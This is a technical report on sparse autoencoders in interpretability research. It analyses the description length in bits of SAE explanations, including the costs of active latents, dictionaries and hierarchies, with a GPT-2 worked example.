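# Description length of sparse autoencoder explanations, including feature interaction weights

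## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of description length

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of entries from a long list. The original activity is a vector of hundreds of numbers with no evident meaning, while the rewritten version uses only a few dozen active units, many of which a person can label. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, offer these rewritten versions as explanations. The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to write it down. An explanation as long as the network would be of little use, because one could copy out the network instead. Researchers disagree about whether SAE explanations are short when every part is counted.

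### Weights, activations and the transformer

Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from each input, so they change with the input. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes new activations for each one.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. First comes an attention block, which moves information between tokens. Then comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream at any layer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to that point. The MLP computes

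output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets (biases), and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry alone. The entries that come out of σ are the layer's neurons.

Most neurons have more than one meaning, which makes them awkward units of explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and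 the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case in which a model with one on-off neuron has to distinguish four mutually exclusive situations. The model's loss is about 0.7 if the neuron fires for two of the situations and about 0.8 if it fires for one, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

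### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

If concepts do correspond to directions, one can try to find the directions. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the vector:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here E is a matrix of weights, a and b are biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, and each latent has a direction d. Together, the directions form the dictionary. Most papers call a latent a "feature", but many also use that word for a concept the network actually represents, which a latent may not be. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation vector has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer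 of 512 neurons.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which drives most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one token, small. They penalise the sum of the activations instead because a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Training could lower this penalty without deactivating any latents by shrinking every f and lengthening every d to match, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also biases the remaining activations downwards. Top-k SAEs avoid both problems by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

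An SAE reconstructs its input vector but does not explain how the network produced that vector. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) object that SAEs compress activations, whereas an account of a mechanism should model what a component does. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Paulo and colleagues also tried a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 32 latents active, substituting the skip transcoder for the MLP raised the model's loss by 0.73 per cent, compared with 1.23 per cent for the plain transcoder and 1.10 per cent for the SAE. The skip transcoder's description length must also include the linear map, which at a width of 768 has 589,824 weights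 (own arithmetic), with nothing to make them sparse.

Two further designs span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent at one layer contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. By Barez and colleagues' formula, a twelve-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices (own arithmetic), compared with 12 for twelve single-layer transcoders. However, later layers do not have to encode again what an earlier latent already represents, which leaves fewer connections to describe. A crosscoder computes one set of latents from the activations of several layers together and reconstructs each layer's activations with a separate decoder. A pattern that persists through ten layers can therefore take up one latent instead of ten. Like an SAE, the standard crosscoder reconstructs activations and does not imitate the computation between them.

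### Two-part codes

The SAE loss penalizes both reconstruction error and the sum of activations. The second penalty favors something like brevity, but a sum of activations is not a length in any unit. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit a description under a stated code.

An invented weather log covers 1,000 days, with one word per day: "clear" on 500 days, "cloud" on 250, "rain" on 125 and "snow" on 125. At 8 bits per character, with a space after each word, the log takes 46,000 bits. The sender can instead begin with a codebook that lists the four words, which takes 176 bits, and then send 0 for clear, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The coded log takes 1,750 bits and the whole message 1,926. This is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits a decoder once and then the data in a form that the decoder can turn back into the original. It shortens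 the message only if coding the data saves more bits than the codebook uses. For a log of only four days, one of each kind, the two-part message takes 185 bits and plain text takes 176.

In general, an event with probability p should get a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, so clear, which fills half the log, gets one bit, and rain, which fills an eighth, gets three. Every probabilistic model of some data is therefore also a code for the data. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978, is to prefer the model M that minimizes L(M) + L(D | M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the data D with it. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) states the principle in this form. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length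 principle* calls this two-part version "crude" because successful applications need refinements, but it is enough for an explanation that already has two parts. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the SAE's decoder as the codebook and the active latents as the coded log.

The length of a description depends on what the receiver already knows. In the weather example, both sides had agreed on the codewords in advance, so the codebook listed only words. If they had also agreed on the words, the message would have taken 1,750 bits. It would have taken one bit if they had agreed that the digit 1 stands for this log. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) therefore defines a function's description length only "under code M", as the length of the shortest hypothesis in that code that yields the function. With neural networks, the sender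 and receiver usually share the architecture, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats this shared knowledge as an implicit prior that gives some networks shorter codes than others. The sender also has to round the weights to some precision, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice shifts the balance between the two parts of the message.

A description length also needs a stated accuracy. A receiver who does not care about the difference between rain and snow can use three words (clear, cloud and wet) and a message of 1,628 bits, which is shorter because it conveys less. SAEs almost never reconstruct activations exactly, so any length reported for them also depends on how much error is permitted. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares bits at a fixed distortion. At a distortion of 0.2, a dictionary whose latents come in blocks described the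 activations of DINOv3, a vision model, in fewer bits than an ordinary SAE did, at every dictionary size and sparsity compared.

Description length is one of several measures of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation) from conciseness (its description length in bits) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Counting entities is easiest, but it counts an elaborate entity the same as a trivial one.

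### Mathematical and semantic descriptions

Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote *Interpretability as Compression*, argued in 2024 that interpretability produces two descriptions, the second built on the first. The first is a mathematical description of the network as unlabelled parts and their relations, such as a list of directions, how strongly each is active (3.2, say), and which ones feed into others. The second is a semantic description, which states in words what the parts represent or do. Each description can be judged on its accuracy and its length, which gives four criteria.

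| | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description | How closely the parts reproduce the original network's behaviour | How many mathematical objects the description uses |
| Semantic description | How well predictions from the words come true | How many words or concepts it needs |

The raw weights are a perfectly accurate but very long mathematical description of the model, with no semantic description. Checking semantic accuracy requires an experiment. For example, if "gender of nouns" is an accurate label for a latent, switching that latent off should leave the model unable to choose the right article.

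Sharkey makes a similar case for SAEs. The error term in the loss favors mathematical accuracy, and the sparsity term favors a short mathematical description. He said sparse latents should also have short labels, but conceded that this observation still lacked a formal justification. He measured mathematical length by counting objects, which is parsimony in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. Converting objects into bits requires a code, and the conversion can change the ranking of explanations.

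### What an explanation describes

Sparse dictionaries serve to explain three different things, and each has its own message and its own rival.

The first thing to describe is a set of activations, the vectors that the network produced on some text. To convey them to the receiver, the sender transmits the decoder once and the active latents for every token, so the message grows with the text. The alternative is to send the plain list of activations. A natural measure of the message's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.

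An explanation may instead describe the network, or one layer of it. The receiver then needs something that computes what the layer computes, on inputs the sender has never seen. The message must include the encoder, because the receiver has to work out which latents are active, but it can omit the latent values for particular tokens. A transcoder fits this purpose. The message has a fixed length however much text the receiver later runs through the transcoder, and the alternative is to send the layer's original weights.

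The last possibility is to describe the network's behaviour on a dataset. Researchers often explain one skill, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, with a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and of the connections between them. Barez and colleagues describe the usual test: a dataset of queries defines the skill, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The sender can leave out anything the network doesn't need for the dataset, so the message can be far shorter, but it isn't guaranteed to describe the network's behaviour on other inputs. A list of the model's answers on the dataset is a short alternative to the circuit.

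An SAE that compresses a layer's activations does not necessarily compress the layer itself. It may encode the activations in a fraction of their original bits, while its dictionary alone takes more bits to store than the layer.

### The costs and the running example

For dictionary learning in general, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) reads the training objective as a sum of three code lengths: the residual error, the sparse coefficients and the dictionary entries. An explanation of a network has to pay for labels and connections as well. The full list is:

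- the active latents, meaning which ones are active on each token and how strongly
- the dictionary
- the verbal labels of the latents
- the connections between latents in different layers, along with any interactions that connections between pairs leave out
- the part of the activations or of the behaviour that the dictionary fails to rebuild

We can compare description lengths using GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Joseph Bloom published an SAE for the residual stream at each layer. The release page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, gives the dictionary size as 32 times the width of the stream, and Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAEs, lists 24,576 latents for layer 6. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the layer 8 SAE and round the number of latents to 25,000. They put its L0 at 65, allow 7 bits per activation (8-bit rounding,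 less the sign bit, because the sign is always positive) and report that it explains 93 per cent of the variance.

The MLP layer compared with the dictionary has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream. Its two matrices hold 4,718,592 weights, or about 37.7 million bits at 8 bits per weight, excluding biases (own arithmetic). This comparison assumes 8 bits per weight for both the layer and the dictionary, although the published SAEs store 32-bit numbers.

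Bloom's SAEs reconstruct the residual stream and do not describe what an MLP layer computes. For explaining the MLP layer, this report therefore uses a hypothetical transcoder of the same size instead of the SAE. The transcoder's L0 of 65 is an assumption, and the 93 per cent figure does not carry over to it.

| Quantity | Value in the running example |
|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 |
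| Weights in one MLP layer | about 4.7 million |
| Latents in the dictionary | 25,000 |
| Latents active per token (L0) | 65 |
| Bits per activation | 7 |
| Bits per weight | 8 |

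## The cost of reporting which latents are active

The list of active latents, with their strengths, is the part of an SAE's message that grows with the text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper bound for its length:

bits per token ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for one activation. To derive the bound, number the latents from 1 to D. If the receiver has no reason to expect one latent more than another, identifying an active one takes log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes another B. An average token has L0 active latents. Inactive latents need no entry, because the receiver sets every latent missing from the list to zero. The bound ignores the few bits that mark where the list ends.

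In the running example, log₂ 25,000 is about 14.6, so each active latent takes 21.6 bits and 65 of them take 1,405. About 950 of those bits identify the latents and 455 give their strengths (own arithmetic). Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with sending the 768 entries of the residual stream directly at 7 bits each, which takes 5,376 bits, or 3.8 times as many. The comparison slightly favours the direct method, because the entries can be negative and the 7 bits leave out the sign. Adding a sign bit to each entry would bring the total to 6,144 bits (own arithmetic).

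The same paper also considers a dictionary so large that every activation vector has its own latent, so L0 is one. The activation at a given position depends on the text up to that point. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences. Identifying one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits, and the bound adds 7 bits for the strength, giving about 2,006 (own arithmetic). The paper gives 13,993, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7. An author confirmed the multiplication when a reader asked about it, but the formula adds the two numbers.

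After the correction, the SAE still has the shortest of the three codes, but the one-latent code is only 1.4 times as long, rather than ten times. The one-latent code is also now much shorter than the direct list of 768 numbers, whereas the printed figure made it much longer. Even the figure of 2,006 bits favors the SAE, because it treats every sequence of tokens as equally likely, and real text is far more predictable. If a good model of English could encode the text at 5 bits per token, 128 tokens would take 640 bits (own arithmetic, with an invented rate), and the one-latent code would be shorter than the SAE's. The one-latent code amounts to sending the text and letting the receiver look up the activation, which nobody would call an explanation of the activation. But the bits per token don't rule it out, so the objection has to be to the size of the dictionary or to the code's uselessness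 to a reader.

### The comparison at equal accuracy

The SAE reconstructs 93 per cent of the variance, whereas the direct list is exact apart from rounding. This makes the comparison unfair by more than the slight amount Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because any code needs many bits for the last few per cent of accuracy.

A fairer comparison would be with a direct code that is allowed the same error. If an entry follows a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² and an average squared error of δ is allowed, the best possible code takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits per entry. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this formula to compare dictionaries at a fixed distortion. For an error of 7 per cent of the variance, it gives ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits per entry, so 768 entries take about 1,470 bits (own arithmetic). Compared with this code, the SAE saves fewer than 70 bits per token, down from 3,971.

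An ideal direct code needs at most 1,470 bits. This figure assumes that the 768 entries are Gaussian, independent and equally variable. For a given variance, a Gaussian takes more bits to encode than any other distribution, and both correlations and unequal variances shorten the code. If, for example, half of the directions in the residual stream held 95 per cent of the variance, the ideal code would use most of its bits on that half and take about 1,010 bits in all (own arithmetic, with an invented spectrum), fewer than the SAE's 1,405.

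Some of the assumptions favour the direct code. The formula describes an ideal scheme that encodes many vectors together, and a practical scheme needs somewhat more bits. The receiver also needs the variances and their directions, which, like the dictionary, are sent only once. Finally, the comparison holds only the squared error fixed, but two reconstructions with the same squared error can disturb the network's later layers by different amounts.

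The SAE's own figure is also too high, because a list of 65 latents encodes their order, which doesn't affect the sum the receiver computes. There are 65! possible orders, so the list wastes log₂ 65!, or 302 bits. Sending the set without its order takes about 648 bits instead of 950, which brings the whole code to about 1,103 (own arithmetic). The sender can save more by giving short codewords to frequently active latents and common strengths.

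Both codes get shorter when they use the statistics of the activations, but the published figures don't show which shrinks more. Finding out would require the covariance of the layer 8 activations and the firing rate of every latent. The figures do support the claim that the SAE's code is roughly as compact as a good general-purpose compressor's. The claim that it is nearly four times shorter depends on comparing it with a code that nobody who accepted a 7 per cent error would use.

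### Independent additivity and the entropy form

A compact code can be unreadable. The bits that a general-purpose compressor produces have no meaning one at a time, and the whole purpose of an SAE is to produce parts that do. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity. An explanation e of a set of latent activations z₁, z₂, … is independently additive if

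e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Addition has its ordinary meaning for activation vectors, but for explanations in words it usually means putting the words side by side, so that latents for "big", "blue" and "ball" together yield "big blue ball". Independent additivity is required because it lets a person study one latent at a time and predict what happens when an experimenter changes one latent and leaves the rest alone. If the meaning of each latent depended on which others were active, nobody could learn a dictionary of 25,000 latents, which has about 312 million pairs (own arithmetic) and far more sets of three or more.

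Any SAE with a linear decoder satisfies independent additivity for the latents' vectors, but their meanings may not add in the same way. A nonlinear decoder could compress further but would mix the contributions of different latents. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, object that the meaning of a latent depends on which others are active alongside it. They point to absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent already covers them. A reader who knows only the general latent's label will then wrongly conclude that the label doesn't apply to those inputs. Independent additivity also concerns only how the decoder combines latents, and the network's later layers may combine them differently.

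When the sender knows how often each latent takes each value, the bound gives way to a more exact formula. The average cost of one latent is its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where v runs over the values the latent can take after rounding, zero included, and p(v) is the share of tokens on which it takes that value. The cost of the whole set is the sum of these entropies. In the running example the average latent is active on 0.26 per cent of tokens. If all 25,000 latents had that rate, reporting which of them were active would take 0.026 bits per latent and 652 bits per token, close to the 648 for an unordered list. If a tenth of the latents accounted for half of all the activity, the total would fall to 604 (own arithmetic).

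The sum of the latents' separate entropies equals the minimum code length only if the latents are statistically independent. If two latents always fire together, the receiver can infer one from the other, so a joint code would need no more bits for the pair than for one. Ayonrinde and colleagues derive the sum from independent additivity, but the derivation is questionable because a sender could compress the latents jointly and the receiver could decompress them before reading them one by one. A better argument for the sum is that it approximates the work of a person who takes in each latent separately. The choice of code affects much of the analysis, including how it treats latents that overlap in meaning.

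### Choosing an SAE by description length

Researchers usually judge SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. This favours ever larger dictionaries, since a larger dictionary can reach the same error with fewer active latents, and the limit of that process is the dictionary with one latent per activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to minimise description length instead. Their procedure has five steps:

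1. Set the largest acceptable loss. This can be the reconstruction error, or the network's own prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.
2. Train a range of SAEs that stay within this limit.
3. Round the latent activations more and more coarsely until the loss passes the limit. This gives the precision that the activations actually need.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent from the distribution of its rounded values, and add up the entropies.
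5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The total description length leaves out the dictionary, on the grounds that it adds a negligible number of bits per token when the dataset is large enough. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it involves training many SAEs to keep one.

The study tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs encoded the images themselves rather than a network's activations. They were BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of images but let the number vary from image to image. Most were trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data. The study compared SAEs of different widths and sparsities that all reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on the test set. Rounding each nonzero activation to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, roughly the variation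 between runs.

With a narrow dictionary and many active latents, the description length grew linearly with L0, because most of the bits encoded the strengths of the active latents. These latents looked like small fragments that could belong to many digits or, when the most latents were active, like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis produces. With a very wide dictionary, only a few latents were active on each image, but identifying them took so many bits that the description was again long. These latents resembled whole digits copied from the dataset. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

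Strokes are sensible units for describing handwriting, so the result supports the method. But it comes from a single small dataset, and the only evidence that strokes are more interpretable than fragments or whole digits is an inspection of a random sample of latents. The description length also started to rise at about the dictionary size where latents that never fire became more common, though this relationship was not tested systematically. If it held for language models, counting dead latents would be a much easier way to find roughly the right width.

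### Splitting one latent into several

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one from the smaller dictionary, an effect known as "feature splitting". The narrower latents sometimes mark a real distinction, but the SAE can also end up with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts, an example Ayonrinde and colleagues take from *Towards Monosemanticity*. They use a toy model to show how minimizing L0 and minimizing description length lead to different choices about whether to split a latent.

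Suppose there are two on-off concepts, A and B, each with its own direction. An SAE can learn one latent for each and activate both when both concepts are present. Or it can learn three latents that never fire together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both, whose direction is the sum of the other two. The reconstruction is identical, but the three-latent version always has the lower L0 because it uses one latent instead of two when both concepts are present, so a sparsity criterion always selects it.

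The bits give a different answer. Let A and B each be present on 10 per cent of tokens.

| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| L0, A and B independent (together on 1 per cent) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Bits per token, A and B independent | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| L0, A and B together on 8 per cent | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Bits per token, A and B together on 8 per cent | 0.938 | 0.685 |

An extra latent for the combination of two concepts lengthens the description when the concepts are independent, but shortens it when they nearly always occur together, because the combination is then common enough to justify its own codeword. By my arithmetic from the paper's formulas, the change happens when the concepts occur together on about 2.5 per cent of tokens, a correlation of only about 0.16. Many pairs of concepts in ordinary text are correlated at least that strongly, so description length discourages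 splitting less than one might hope.

The two versions differ only because each latent is coded separately. A joint code for A and B would take 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.680 in the correlated one, whichever latents the SAE used (own arithmetic). The criterion selects the set of latents that comes closer to this minimum, which is the set whose members are closer to independent. Independence is a reasonable property for separate units of explanation, but it doesn't ensure that each latent stands for one concept. In the correlated case, the criterion selects a latent for "A and B" alongside the other two.

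*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) assumes that activations are sums of known concept directions at right angles to each other, and measures how far each latent is from the nearest single concept. It proves that requiring latents to be closer to single concepts can never make the best achievable code shorter or more accurate. Under some further assumptions, this requirement makes the best achievable code strictly worse whenever the best code mixes concepts. The paper measures code length by L0, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to length in bits.

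Suppose, with the numbers above, that the dictionary has room for only one latent for the pair, and that A and B coincide on 8 per cent of tokens. A latent for B alone is active on 10 per cent of tokens and misses A on 10 per cent. A latent for the sum of A and B that fires whenever B is present has the same L0, but is wrong only on the 4 per cent of tokens where one concept appears without the other. If A and B are independent, the mixed latent is wrong on 18 per cent of tokens, and the pure latent is more accurate (own arithmetic). In general, the mixed latent is more accurate when the two concepts occur together more often than the chosen one occurs without its partner. This condition depends on how often the concepts coincide, and Mencattini and colleagues give cases in which the latents merge with no correlation at all.

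The problem remains if we count bits instead of active latents. The mixed latent takes 0.469 bits per token, compared with 0.685 for the three-latent dictionary. Its errors amount to a fifth of the average squared length of the activations, so a strict limit on the loss would exclude it. A limit of 25 per cent would allow it, and the shortest description would then contain a latent with two meanings (own arithmetic). How well description length works as a proxy for interpretability therefore depends on how much accuracy we require.

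Mencattini and colleagues also tested common interpretability measures on real SAEs for Gemma, a family of open language models. They reasoned that if one SAE is both sparser and more accurate than another, its latents should be less pure. But in 89 per cent of such pairs of top-k SAEs, the sparser, more accurate one scored higher on AutoInterp, in which a language model writes labels for latents and tests them. They conclude that AutoInterp is unreliable. This does not necessarily follow, because their theorem concerns the purest SAE possible at a given sparsity and error, and nobody trained these SAEs for purity. One SAE can be sparser, more accurate and purer than another that falls short of that limit. The toy model also has fewer latents than concepts, and it may be a poor guide to dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents.

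### Hierarchies

Some concepts are special cases of others. Every bird is an animal, so a latent for "animal" tells the receiver something about whether to expect "bird". An SAE that minimises L0 will tend to learn two latents that exclude each other, "bird" and "animal other than a bird", because then only one of them is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a tree instead, in which the sender first reports whether "animal" is active and mentions "bird" only if it is. The costs are

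separate latents: H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B)

tree: H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B|A)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of "animal" and "bird", p_B|A is the probability of "bird" given "animal", and H(p) is the entropy of an on-off variable with probability p. The tree takes fewer bits even though its L0 is higher. The paper prints that L0 as p_A + p_B|A, but it should be p_A + p_B, since the child is active on only a fraction p_B of all tokens.

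The saving from a tree can be tiny. If 10 per cent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, separate latents for birds and other animals take 0.573 bits and the tree takes 0.569. The saving is larger for common concepts. If 50 per cent of tokens concern animals and 25 per cent concern birds, the separate latents take 1.62 bits and the tree takes 1.50. The saving is also larger against a flat dictionary in which "animal" and "bird" are both active on every bird and the sender ignores the link between them. That dictionary takes 0.755 bits in the 10 per cent case (own arithmetic). Most latents in a large dictionary are rare, so trees would do little to shorten the code of an SAE that has already split its concepts into exclusive parts. Their advantage would be keeping a general "animal" latent, which people can label and use, without requiring extra bits.

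A tree also keeps independent additivity in a weaker form. The reader can understand each tree separately, though no longer each latent, and each child has only one path back to its root. Such trees are expected to be shallow.

### Several explanations with the same L0

Sparsity and reconstruction error can also leave it unclear which latents explain a given activation. For example, a dictionary might contain two perpendicular directions of length one, d₁ and d₂, and a third, d₃ = (d₂ − d₁)/√2. The activation d₁ + d₂ then also equals 2d₁ + √2 d₃. Both decompositions have an L0 of 2 and no reconstruction error, but they give different explanations. If the labels are "French" for d₁, "cooking" for d₂ and "cooking, not French" for d₃, the first explanation is "French, cooking" and the second is "strongly French, and cooking that isn't French".

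In practice the encoder produces one of the two explanations, but a different encoder for the same dictionary might produce the other. Many SAEs are also trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, which is 2 for the first explanation and 3.4 for the second. The penalty breaks the tie in favor of the first, but only as a side effect, since it is used as a substitute for L0.

Description length offers a better-justified way to break the tie. If the "French" latent has strength 1 on a quarter of its active tokens and strength 2 on one in 64, stating the strength takes 2 bits in the first explanation and 6 in the second (own arithmetic, with invented frequencies). The first explanation is therefore shorter, unless the third latent takes far fewer bits to report than the second. This argument is somewhat circular, because how common each strength is depends on how the encoder has resolved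 similar ties on all other tokens. An encoder that always chose the second explanation would make its strengths common, and they would then take few bits to state. Description length can compare two complete encoders, but it can settle a tie on a single activation only after most of the other choices have been made.

### Training on a code length

Choosing the SAE with the shortest code from a set of trained SAEs does not change how they are trained. Ayonrinde and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss. But computing the entropy of many continuous activations is very hard, and rounding them first produces a step function, which has zero slope, as L0 does.

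*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rounding every latent to 0 or 1. The rounding step has no usable slope, so training substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The loss has three terms: the reconstruction error, an entropy computed from each latent's average activation over a batch of 512 vectors, and a penalty on the covariance between different latents. The covariance penalty reduces only linear dependence between pairs, but this pushes the latents towards full independence, under which coding them one by one wastes no bits. The printed entropy formula includes only the active state of each latent. The full entropy has another term for the inactive state, which makes up about a seventh of the total for a latent that fires on 0.26 per cent of tokens (own arithmetic).

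The first test of the method used artificial vectors. Each was a sum of directions from a set of r, with each direction included with probability 1/2, so each vector contains exactly r bits. The autoencoder's estimates closely matched r whatever the dictionary size, while the same autoencoder without the entropy and covariance terms gave clearly higher values. Training on code length can therefore find a shorter code than training on reconstruction alone, at least where a short binary code exists.

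They then measured activations of Llama 3.2-1B, a small open language model, on 262,144 passages of text. The entropy grew with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off, which happened later and at a higher value in deeper layers. If the same is true of ordinary SAEs, the values behind an average such as 1,405 bits per token differ considerably between layers and between the beginning and end of a text.

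Cho and colleagues also report that their autoencoder avoids latents that fire on a large share of inputs and yields more interpretable latents than the SAEs they compared it with. They judged interpretability with their own labelling method, which uses a language model to look for what the texts that activate a latent have in common. The autoencoder loses accuracy because its latents are only on or off and don't record how strongly a concept is present. A variant combines several binary latents into one graded value, which recovers some of the information but takes more bits.

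### Latents in blocks

Some concepts have more than one dimension. The orientation of a curve, for example, runs through a full circle, and a circle needs two coordinates. An ordinary SAE covers the circle with many latents, each for a narrow range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* replaces single latents with blocks of b directions that switch on and off together. An active block has b coordinates, which can be negative and give a position within the concept's low-dimensional space.

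Blocks save bits because the sender identifies each active block rather than each direction in it. Suppose the 25,000 latents of the running example formed about 8,333 blocks of three, with 22 blocks active per token. Identifying the active blocks would take 217 bits instead of 648. Each of the 66 coordinates would need a sign and so take 8 bits, for a total of 528 bits instead of 455. The full cost would fall from about 1,103 bits to 745 (own arithmetic). This assumes that active latents come in such groups. If they don't, more blocks have to be active to reach the same accuracy, and the saving disappears.

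The evidence that they do comes from DINOv3, the vision model whose activations took fewer bits in blocks than with an ordinary SAE. The study covered 288 dictionaries in three designs, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active at a time, and up to 32 dimensions per block. To decide how much error to allow, the researchers degraded the activations step by step and watched how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the activations had lost 20 per cent of their variance, while estimating depth called for an error of about 10 per cent. The description length at a given error then had four parts:

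L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N

Here C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks out of G, and N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. The code part covers the coordinates, and the residual part covers the correction needed to reach the required accuracy, so a dictionary that reconstructs badly needs more bits for the residual. This addresses the objection that the GPT-2 comparison used codes with different errors. Larger blocks leave a smaller residual but have more coordinates to send.

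At the 20 per cent error, the design with perpendicular directions inside each block gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. In a separate measurement, blocks with 16 dimensions available also used only 2 to 4 of them on average. For the design closest to an ordinary SAE, with free encoder and decoder weights, the best size was between 1 and 3, where a block of size 1 is a single latent. All these minima are shallow and the grid of sizes was coarse, so the paper treats the general advantage of blocks over single directions as more reliable than any particular size.

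Dooms and colleagues found that multidimensional shapes are common in language models too. Their latents respond to a quadratic function of the activation, so one latent can pick out an ellipsoid, while an ordinary SAE latent picks out one side of a plane. They consider description length the natural measure of such latents' complexity, but they train with a sparsity penalty that doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Their results make it plausible that blocks would shorten the code for GPT-2 too. The size of the saving would depend on how many of GPT-2's concepts need more than one direction. The researchers who measured DINOv3 used patches of images, where position, lighting and orientation vary continuously in a way that much of language does not.

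## The cost of the dictionary and of the labels

Besides the active latents, the sender has to transmit the dictionary once. In the running example, the decoder has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each. That is 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The encoder is the same size (own arithmetic, excluding biases).

### Repaying the decoder

A receiver who only wants the activations needs the decoder but not the encoder. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues' figures, the SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with listing the 768 numbers directly. After about 39,000 tokens, or about 300 sequences of 128 tokens, the total savings match the bits needed to send the decoder. Over a billion tokens, the decoder adds 0.15 bits to the roughly 1,400 needed for each token (own arithmetic), which is why their criterion for choosing an SAE can leave the dictionary out.

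Repayment takes longer against a direct code that is allowed the same 7 per cent error as the SAE (all rows own arithmetic).

| SAE code, bits per token | Direct code, bits per token | Tokens needed to repay the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1,405 | 5,376 (nearly exact) | 39,000 |
| 1,103 (latents sent without their order) | 1,470 (same error) | 415,000 |
| 1,405 | 1,470 (same error) | 2.2 million |
| 1,103 | 1,010 (same error, invented unequal variances) | never |

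Even 2.2 million tokens is a small corpus next to the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. So if the SAE's code saves anything per token, the decoder's length hardly matters.

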